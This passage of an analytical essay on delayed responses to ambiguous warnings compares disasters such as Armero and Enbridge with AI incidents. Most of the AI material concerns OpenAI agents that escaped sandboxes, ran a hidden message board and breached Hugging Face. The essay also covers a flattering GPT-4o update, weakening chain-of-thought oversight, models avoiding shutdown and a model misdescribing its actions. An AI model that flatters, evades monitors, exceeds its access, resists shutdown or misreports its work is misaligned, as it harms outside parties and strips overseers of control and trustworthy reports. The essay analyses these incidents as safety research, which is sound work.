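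Clear authority fits the outcomes best. In all four prompt cases, one person had the authority to decide and used it. In Armero, agencies passed messages to one another, but nobody roused the town. At Enbridge, operators, analysts, shift leaders and managers each relied on someone else's judgement. Clear authority is not enough, however. Ray Nagin had it before Hurricane Katrina, and Boris Johnson had it in the autumn of 2020, but both delayed.

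### How much six cases can show

A perfect match between one feature and six outcomes is weaker evidence than it looks. If authority had nothing to do with speed, and a coin toss decided whether each case had a clear decision-maker, there would still be a 1 in 32 chance of perfectly separating the four prompt cases from the two delayed ones, in one direction or the other. With four unrelated features to test, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is about 12 percent.

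The labels are also open to dispute, because whoever fills in the table already knows how each case ended. Authority at Oroville looks clear because Honea took charge. If he had driven straight home, the discussion on top of the dam might have continued, and the same legal arrangements would look confused.

The six cases are also not typical. La Soufrière became well known because its false alarm cost so much and scientists quarrelled in public. Volcanologists do sometimes study eruptions that come to nothing. *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)* (Beauducel and Besson, 2008), for example, was presented at a conference session on "failed" eruptions. Pipeline investigators mostly see real leaks. S&P Global reports that the NTSB also criticised a slow control room response to a 2023 leak in the Gulf of Mexico, but that is another miss and provides no evidence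 about the alarms that operators correctly dismissed.

These cases can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that officials always give reversible orders promptly. They also give researchers reason to test whether unclear authority causes delay. They cannot show how often a harmless explanation turns out to be wrong. To measure that, researchers would need a record of every warning, like the one American forecasters keep for tornadoes. A pipeline company could start by counting how many of its leak alarms were caused by column separation rather than a leak.

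## What AI companies did when their models misbehaved

AI companies have begun to publish accounts of incidents in which their own systems misbehaved. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published the most detailed accounts, so most of what outsiders know about companies' decisions in these incidents concerns one company, whose own reputation is at stake.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. In a post on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had done well in automated tests and that users in a trial had liked it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but they had no measurement to support this because the company had no test for flattery. OpenAI trusted the good results and released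 the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The testers' unease was an ambiguous warning, since it might have reflected only a change of tone. But the downside of holding back the update, C, would have been small, because the previous version worked and OpenAI could have released the new one a week later, after checking what was bothering the testers. When C is that small, even a modest chance of harm to millions of users justifies a delay. But testers probably also feel uneasy about some updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI has not said how often this happens.

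The withdrawal itself was quick, but by then the warning was no longer ambiguous and a working replacement was ready. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, staff could tell from users' reactions that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

### From late May to the Hugging Face breach

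In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training new models to work as agents. It ran them in isolated computer environments called sandboxes, and for many tasks it did not allow them to use the internet or communicate with one another. Some agents did both anyway. They left notes for each other on an internal server, which became an unofficial message board. The first note, on 12 May, was a request for a missing file.

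OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives most of the dates. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and found that agents in the test were using the message board. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

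Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders found signs that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again and started another message board.

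Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for ways to pass their test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later studied the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

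Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether any of its data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI staff received another alert and began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, asked Hugging Face about them, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

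| Interval | What was happening | Main stage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May to 27 June | One team has seen forbidden activity, and agents carry on | Escalation | About 32 days |
| 27 June to 5 July | On-call staff know of the message board and advise against stopping the test | Interpreting, possibly authorising | 8 days |
| 5 to 7 July | Responders repair the server and tests resume | Interpreting | 2 days |
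| 7 to 19 July | Agents breach Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI sees it | Noticing | 12 days |
| 19 to 20 July | Staff trace the alert and connect it with Hugging Face | Interpreting | 1 day |
| 20 to 25 July | Staff shut down the model chiefly responsible | Carrying out | 5 days |

About 55 days passed between the first sighting and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Escalation took up the largest share of that time, though OpenAI does not say whom the team told in May or whether the team saw any danger in its findings. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although on-call staff had found the board eight days earlier. What the team and the on-call staff had found did not reach the people deciding whether to resume.

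Without that knowledge, the July responders plausibly attributed the outage to a security flaw in a piece of software. They found a real flaw and fixed it. Enbridge's staff had similarly found an explanation for their alarms before restarting the pipeline, but the explanation at OpenAI was partly true, which probably made it more convincing. It explained how the agents had gained control of the server, but not why agents in a test were trying to do so.

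### The decision not to stop

The advice of 27 June is the only point in OpenAI's account where staff considered stopping the test before the breach and chose not to. By then they knew that agents were communicating and using the server to reach other parts of the network. Stopping would have interrupted some research but no customer's work, and staff could have restarted the test the next day. The usual argument for waiting was also weaker because a stop was so easy to reverse and staff could have investigated just as well with the test switched off.

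Still, the decision looks worse now than it did then. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cheating of this general kind as common in AI training, and most of it consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website. Staff who stopped a run at every sign of cheating might stop runs constantly. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff dismissed that month without harm following, so outsiders cannot tell whether this one stood out. It also gives no reason for the advice and does not say whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the test themselves.

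OpenAI judged its response slightly differently in two documents it published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter article for the public that they "should have". Both documents add that this is with the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI also promised in the article to set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If those rules were unclear in June, the case resembles Armero and Enbridge, where several people knew something and each could leave the decision to someone else.

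No outside investigator has checked this part of OpenAI's account. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and read more than a thousand records of what the agents did, but their remit did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's handling of the incident. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Fukushima had four inquiries, but the only account of OpenAI's decisions in June and July is its own. A company in that position has a reason to say that its staff did not understand the situation rather than that they understood and carried on, just as TEPCO had a reason to deny that it hesitated.

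### Twelve days without an alarm

OpenAI had software that could have detected the attack on Hugging Face. This software, called chain-of-thought monitoring, automatically checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flags signs of cheating or intrusion. OpenAI was already using it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

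That claim probably makes the miss look more avoidable than it was. During the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques for detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A monitor adjusted after the event should do well on that event, so its performance is weaker evidence of whether the version available in early July would have caught it. Even so, some monitoring would have had a better chance of catching it than none, and the agents discussed their plans openly.

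The alert on 19 July came from agents' separate activity against OpenAI's own systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the attack from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server.

Shutting down the model then took several more days. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and by 23 July believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July staff found and shut down one more version from the same family. OpenAI may have spent some of that time deciding how much to shut down, which the report does not separate from the time spent doing it. A large AI company can also have many copies of a model running for different teams, and staff have to find them all.

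### The incident of 20 September

OpenAI had expanded its monitoring by September, and the next incident went very differently. On Sunday 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet from a sandbox and questioned a public chatbot to help with a research question it had been set. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert sounded about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query. A staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

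| Step | May to July | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | An internal team saw activity in late May, but nobody saw the July breach for days | About 12 minutes |
| Reaching a person who could respond | Weeks | 3 minutes |
| Stopping the run or test | Began on 19 July | About two and a half hours after the alert |

Neither Stan nor TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which both draw on OpenAI's incident report, explains why the manual stop took so long. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, in which case nobody knew there was still a decision to make. Staff may have spent the time checking whether the alert was real, or looking for someone who could approve ending an expensive run. They may also have tried to stop it at once and found that they couldn't. The remedies for not noticing that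 a decision was needed would be very different from those for being unable to carry it out.

The month before, OpenAI had announced a 30-minute limit for deciding whether to pause after a severe alert. If it classed this alert as severe, its staff also missed that limit by two hours. They acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but that may only mean somebody pressed a button, so it does not show how soon anyone understood the alert.

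The automatic stop failed, much as remote control of the vent valves failed at Fukushima. Such a failure can even lengthen a delay if people expect the automatic stop to work and have not practised acting without it. The agent did little harm during the two and a half hours in September, but the same delay would have mattered more on 11 July, when agents went from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours.

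### What OpenAI gave up afterwards

After the July breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August and referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it remained so when the technical report came out eight days later.

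The new monitoring is a permanent expense. OpenAI estimates that it uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run. The company has not given a dollar figure for the pause or the delayed research.

The breach was one of OpenAI's two reasons for slowing down. The company had also found that its forthcoming model Astra, which had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety framework. That level required stronger safeguards before development could continue at full speed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had slowed one of its own models for this reason before.

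The September incident led to a second, broader pause. OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume after confirming that the fix worked and having people attack the system to look for other gaps. It abandoned training the model involved and planned to start a new run. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) argues that the escape showed August's improvements were insufficient. A few days later, the company decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

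| Decision | What stopped | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| First training pause, late July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks |
| Hold on the largest run | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Second pause, September | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | No date given when OpenAI announced it |
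| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Public release | OpenAI withheld this version |

OpenAI could not know in advance how long the second pause would last or how much it would cost, because its end depended on the repair and the extra testing.

### Do companies act late, or do they pay for caution?

OpenAI's conduct from May to July supports the view that companies act late. It had seen disallowed behaviour weeks before the breach, had an easy way to stop it, and resumed testing two days after finding that its server had been compromised. But from late July onwards it held up its own products while competitors kept working, which supports the opposite view. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, had just insisted that it did not need to slow down, and that both companies were expected to sell shares to the public. OpenAI could lose customers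 and investors by delaying its products at such a time.

The two views conflict less when the dates are considered, because nearly all the expensive decisions came after the breach. Before it, OpenAI would have borne the losses from any interruption to its tests, while much of the harm from a missed warning would have fallen on outsiders such as Hugging Face. After 21 July, another breach would also badly damage OpenAI. The company would therefore have had reason to stop a model on weaker evidence, closer to the level that suited everyone else, even if nobody there had become more cautious by temperament. Research on football coaches by Zeelenberg and colleagues suggests a second reason for the change, which is that people who have just suffered an avoidable loss expect to regret it if they do nothing again.

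Neither explanation fits the early delay perfectly. Both require somebody to have weighed the downsides of stopping against the danger, but for most of May and June the people with authority seem not to have known they had a decision to make.

A company's actions before anyone outside it has been harmed are a better test of whether it will make sacrifices for caution. One earlier case counts in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for very long tasks, saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed, and withdrew access. It restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring. The company published this account on 20 July, the day it connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. The pause was a prompt response to an uncertain warning, but the model was in limited internal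 use, so stopping it was probably a far smaller sacrifice than the later pauses.

The September pause is stronger evidence. OpenAI itself detected that an agent had asked a chatbot some questions, and it suspended work on its most capable models within five days. But the company was already under intense scrutiny. The Senate was investigating the Hugging Face breach, and Australia had just revealed that an OpenAI agent had got round restrictions on a government health statistics site in June. A company that cared only about avoiding blame might also have paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given a different motive in August. He told Alex Heath, in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did not behave as intended, and said, "I think it is a good time to slow down."

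OpenAI's record may look worse than its rivals' partly because it has published more of it. TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for slower development.

### The charge of late disclosure

Critics have also accused OpenAI of being slow to inform others. Three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and published it 36 days after the first announcement.

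A more serious complaint followed in September. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had stayed quiet about the posts for weeks. The day after the researchers published, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

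In a reply quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had announced the Hugging Face incident the day after discovering it. It said it had regarded the wiki episode as similar to examples of misbehaviour it had already published, and that neither it nor other AI developers had "a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. On 16 September it released its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on incidents from the previous six months.

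The reply is reasonable for the wiki. Posts on a disused website harmed few people, and a company that announced every oddity in training could make the serious cases harder to notice. The reply is weaker for the Australian case. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's agent got past the restrictions on the health statistics site in June and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. But for about three months, the officials responsible for the site could not respond to the intrusion by checking the site, repairing it or taking it offline, because the only people who could have warned them worked for another organisation.

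## Uncertain evidence of AI misbehaviour against certain shutdown costs

OpenAI's existing products kept working throughout the July breach, and its later pauses mainly delayed research and new models. No company has yet had to decide whether to shut off an AI system that hospitals, banks and government offices all rely on. Shutting off such a system, like imposing a lockdown, would harm many people who had nothing to do with the problem.

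Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that essential institutions may fail together if they depend on the same models. A shutdown would also cut off service to all of them at once. Widespread dependence on one model therefore raises both L, the harm a disaster would do, and C, the harm done by stopping the model.

### Why the evidence would be ambiguous

Models often cheat in tests, so a company can't treat every instance as an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its own tests. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating they had identified by hand. They warn that a model may have cheated even if the monitor flags nothing.

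Even when a model has clearly misbehaved, the cause may be mundane. In one AISI test of hacking ability, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Observers could interpret the incident as an AI system attacking its examiners or as a program persisting at a task it couldn't solve.

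OpenAI's agents were in a similar position during the attack on Hugging Face in July. Of the tasks they discussed on their message board, 93 percent came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The company also found that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents were just as dangerous to Hugging Face even though these causes make them seem less sinister.

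Mistakes and deception are also hard to tell apart in everyday work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose reports convince reviewers that the systems have accomplished something when they haven't. Such a report might be worded the same way whether it was a mistake or an attempt to deceive.

People interpret the same incident differently. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), the researcher Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that people often dismiss misbehaviour in working products as "glitches". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues, by contrast, that the word "rogue" treats software as if it were human and obscures more important issues. Safety researchers often call a limited incident that reveals a larger danger a "warning shot". The writer Gwern, quoted in a discussion of *The myth of AI warning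 shots as cavalry*, objects that the label is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because anyone who doubts the larger danger will see only a minor bug.

A model's written reasoning can sometimes show whether it knew it was overstepping its limits. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", which it would be unlikely to write if it had simply misunderstood those limits. But such evidence is becoming less informative. AISI has found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could weaken.

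### What one alarm would justify

Suppose that 1 percent of models are dangerous, meaning that they will cause a disaster unless somebody stops them. A test sounds an alarm for 90 percent of dangerous models and 9 percent of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 90 of them set off the alarm. So do 891 of the 9,900 harmless models. If the alarm sounds, the probability that the model is dangerous is

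90 / (90 + 891) = 9.2 percent

The alarm makes danger about nine times as likely as before, but about ten in every eleven alarms are still false.

The company could pause the model, perhaps by cutting off its internet access for a few days while staff investigate, or shut it down for every customer. Suppose either step would prevent the disaster, and the pause would cost 1 percent of the possible loss and the shutdown 20 percent. Under the cost-loss rule, each step is worth taking if the probability of disaster exceeds its percentage. One alarm puts that probability between 1 and 20 percent, so it justifies the pause but not the shutdown.

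If each disaster would do 100 units of harm, pausing all 981 models that set off the alarm would do 981 units of harm and prevent 9,000. Shutting them all down would prevent the same 9,000 but do 19,620.

| Evidence | Probability of danger | Pause (threshold 1 percent) | Shutdown (threshold 20 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm stays silent | 0.1 percent | No | No |
| No test yet | 1 percent | Breaks even | No |
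| One alarm | 9.2 percent | Yes | No |
| Two independent alarms | 50 percent | Yes | Yes, if a pause would not be enough |

A pause also gives staff time to run a second test. If that test has the same error rates and also raises an alarm, the probability of danger rises to about 50 percent. If it raises no alarm, the probability falls to 1.1 percent, close to its starting value. These figures assume that the two tests are independent. Two monitors that check the same transcript from the same broken test will probably make the same mistake.

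A single alarm would also justify a shutdown if the company improved the test until fewer than about 3.6 percent of harmless models set off the alarm, or if it reduced the cost of the shutdown from 20 percent of the possible loss to about 9 percent. Reducing the cost by narrowing the shutdown may be easier than improving the test. The company could, for example, turn off one risky feature or keep an older model ready to take over, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

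At a 9.2 percent probability, a pause is worthwhile if it prevents more than about 11 percent of the disaster's harm.

Real companies do not have these numbers. Nobody knows what share of models is dangerous, and without a collection of dangerous models to test an alarm on, it is hard to measure how often the alarm catches them.

### Simulated crises

The American research organisation RAND has asked officials to practise for a much worse emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, the first in spring 2025, in which participants played the US president's most senior security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had served at the highest level. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of officials.

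The scenario began with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

While the cause was unknown, participants disagreed about what to do, because the right response depended on the attacker. If China was responsible, they thought the United States should respond assertively and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If the attacker was a runaway AI system, they would need China's help to contain it. They found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

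Participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards preventive action, even if it was disruptive. All four groups wanted to shut down systems that might be infected, but they doubted that the government could do so. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how a shutdown would affect the economy and society, so they wanted a way to shut down the riskiest systems without stopping everything.

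Once they knew that AI was responsible, all four groups wanted to attack it. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted international cooperation, including with China.

Exercises like this are better at revealing missing tools than at predicting decisions. Smith and colleagues do not count how many participants favoured each option. Their scenario also raised the idea of shutting down digital systems, so unsurprisingly every group discussed it. More importantly, 26 people in the scenario were already dead when the exercise began, so participants knew there was a disaster even though they did not know who had caused it. An official who has seen only a suspicious log entry might be much less willing to act.

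A simulation in Washington in April 2025 came closer to that situation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how people at a technology symposium played foreign governments and American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, and later saw signs of foreign interference and hints that China had developed AI that matched human abilities. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. The institute does not report how many people took part or what they decided, so the exercise provides no evidence about whether officials would delay.

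*Preparing for a warning shot* similarly argues that almost nobody is working out how to respond to such incidents, especially ambiguous ones. More officials are practising their responses, though. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

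### Would caught misbehaviour lead to a halt?

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research doubted that catching AI models misbehaving would lead to a halt. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares was just as doubtful that warning shots would much change how governments act.

Soares based this prediction on Covid-19. Even after a pandemic that killed millions of people, governments had not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous or contagious. A ban on AI would be harder to agree on because companies expect to make enormous profits from AI, whereas few people had a strong interest in continuing gain-of-function research. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is also more abstract. Soares therefore saw little reason to expect governments to agree on an AI ban after only a warning.

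Some readers replied that Covid-19 was only one example, and that governments had restricted chemical weapons and slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. But one of them recalled a researcher's conclusion that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, which is hardly true of AI. Another reader thought that even if governments did nothing, a warning could be useful by persuading companies to do more safety work.

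Soares's prediction about governments held up well in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause", because China would not (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). The breach may also have been too mild to change many minds. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that an effective warning has to be visceral as well as sudden, and few people outside the industry felt any effect from the breach.

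Companies' behaviour was more mixed. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were communicating without permission but advised against stopping the test, much as Shlegeris would have expected. After the breach, the company quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the main model involved and delayed other training. But on 3 September, about six weeks after discovering its part in the attack, it released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra.

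The best evidence against Shlegeris is OpenAI's decision at the end of September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could exceed a user's instructions and then describe its actions inaccurately. OpenAI caught this misbehaviour in tests and acted before any customer was harmed. But no customer depended on the model yet, so cancelling it was much easier than withdrawing a product already in use.

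Soares and OpenAI both called the July breach a "warning shot". Soares told Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (*OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026) that people should respond by not making models smarter, while OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger safeguards and should slow down when they fell behind. People who agree that an incident is a serious warning can still disagree about whether it calls for a halt.

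### Is AI easier to stop than an epidemic?

A lockdown disrupts almost everyone's life, and children can't get back the months of school they miss. A company can stop one AI model, or cut off only that model's internet access, and leave its other products running. It can also store the weights and restart the model later. Shutting down a model also takes effect faster. A model on a company's own servers stops when staff turn it off, whereas deaths continue for weeks after a lockdown begins because many people are already infected.

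These differences lower C, so a company should be willing to act on weaker evidence than a government considering a lockdown. But they apply only while the company controls every copy of the AI. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, has described a possible future in which AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Those agents would spread much like a disease, and turning off the developer's servers would not stop them.

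Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology rate the seriousness of a loss of control on a five-level scale, according to how reversible it is. At level 3, several warning signs may appear together, but people can still correct the problem. At level 4, they may be losing that ability because the system is concealing what it does or working against safety measures. Stopping a system is therefore easiest when the evidence is weakest, and waiting for proof could lose the advantage that AI has over an epidemic.

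When a shutdown is easy to reverse, people may restart too soon, so it helps only if staff use the time to find out what went wrong. Enbridge's staff twice restarted a broken pipeline, and OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding that somebody had taken control of its server.

### The sceptics' case

Some philosophers think the danger is overstated. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the claim that AI systems will resist being turned off and finds the evidence thin. In the most thorough experiment it discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and, partway through, told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

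Much of this resistance disappeared when the researchers told the models to comply. The rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a separate study, researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three models exactly how to shut themselves down, and all three did. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the behaviour, and notes that the task involved no serious harm.

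If a model ignored a shutdown instruction during a maths test because its instructions were unclear, that is a good reason not to infer from the test that AI will try to take over. It is less reassuring about accidents, because companies also give unclear instructions to models they have released, and a model that ignores a shutdown instruction because it misunderstood can still do damage.

Thorstad also argues that designing models so that people can always shut them down can make them perform worse, a loss known as a safety tax. Whether that loss is justified depends on how likely and how severe the danger is.

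The same disagreement affects the worked example, in which a shutdown costs 20 percent of the possible loss. People who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether to shut down, because they estimate the possible loss differently. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. For someone who thinks an alarm could be a sign of that, shutting down even a major service would cost far less than 1 percent of the possible loss, and one alarm would be more than enough to justify it. A sceptic who expects at worst another data breach might think the shutdown would do more harm than the breach.

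### Rival companies and dependent customers

Competition gives companies another reason to delay. Curi and colleagues report that AI executives increasingly believe they cannot safely slow down alone, and want governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. By 12 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*).

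Such appeals may be sincere, but they also shift responsibility for the delay to others. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, said neither company was acting responsibly.

When a company with rivals shuts down its model, the public loses less because many customers can switch to another, but the company loses more because those customers may never come back. It may therefore keep running a model that the public would be better off without. Stopping alone also prevents less harm if the rival's model has the same fault.

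A joint pause would remove much of a company's fear of losing customers to competitors. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed coordinating a pause with other AI companies. Agreement might be difficult. A pause in developing new models would leave existing services running, but if all the companies had to withdraw models already in use, their customers would have no other provider to switch to.

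If a large AI provider shut down suddenly, its competitors might not have enough computing power to take on its customers. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

Participants in RAND's exercises wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. Backups would also make it easier to shut down an AI service before anyone was sure it was dangerous. If backups reduced the cost of the shutdown in the worked example from 20 percent of the possible loss to 5 percent, a single alarm would justify the shutdown.

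## Rules that decide in advance when to act

Even when one alarm justifies a shutdown, somebody has to order it, perhaps at night and against colleagues' advice. The main proposed remedy for delay is to make as much of the decision as possible in advance, when nobody is under pressure. Four methods do this in different ways.

| Device | How the town below the dam could use it | Cause of delay it addresses |
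|---|---|---|
| Pre-set trigger | The plan requires an evacuation when the pressure passes a fixed level | Arguing about the threshold on the night |
| Reversed burden of proof | The mayor evacuates at 3 a.m. unless the engineer has shown that the wall is sound | Waiting for proof of danger |
| Authority close to the danger | The night technician may sound the sirens | Slow escalation |
| Legal protection | Nobody can sue or dismiss the technician for an honest false alarm | Blame avoidance |

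### Pre-set triggers

With a pre-set trigger, officials weigh the cost of evacuating (C) against the loss it would prevent (L) months before an emergency. The town council could decide that a 5 percent chance of dam failure justifies evacuation, ask engineers which sensor readings imply that chance, and write those readings into the plan. During the emergency, the mayor only has to check the sensors against the plan. If the dam holds, the evacuation order is also easier to defend because the plan required it. Even a mayor with omission bias might act sooner, because doing nothing would break the rule.

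Some triggers take effect without anyone's approval. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day. Trading halted this way four times in March 2020 and resumed each time. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and suspended it within a week. Under that rule, a 7 percent fall closed the market for the rest of the day, and investors seem to have rushed to sell before they were locked in. A badly chosen trigger can therefore help cause the event it is meant to contain.

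When a rule depends on people to carry it out, they may rarely follow it. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not at the right speed and angle by a set height. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that pilots landed anyway in about 97 percent of such cases. Nearly all of those landings end safely, so pilots have little reason to think the rule matters. Lee County's plan before Hurricane Ian and Enbridge's 10-minute rule also failed because staff did not follow them.

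### A reversed burden of proof

Officials usually wait for somebody to show that a danger is real before they act, but a rule can reverse the burden of proof so that they act unless somebody shows there is no danger. Toyota's factories have long used a version of this. When a worker sees a fault and pulls a cord, a team leader comes to look, and the line stops unless the leader has cleared the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work area.

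OpenAI adopted a similar rule in August 2026. For the most severe alerts, it gives responders 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false and expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

The earlier example of 10,000 AI models shows when such a rule helps. An alarm sounded for 981 of the models, and 90 of those were dangerous. Suppose that in half an hour staff can clear four in five of the false alarms and prove the danger in half of the real ones, and never clear a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose also that each disaster does 100 units of harm, each full shutdown does 20 and each pause does 1.

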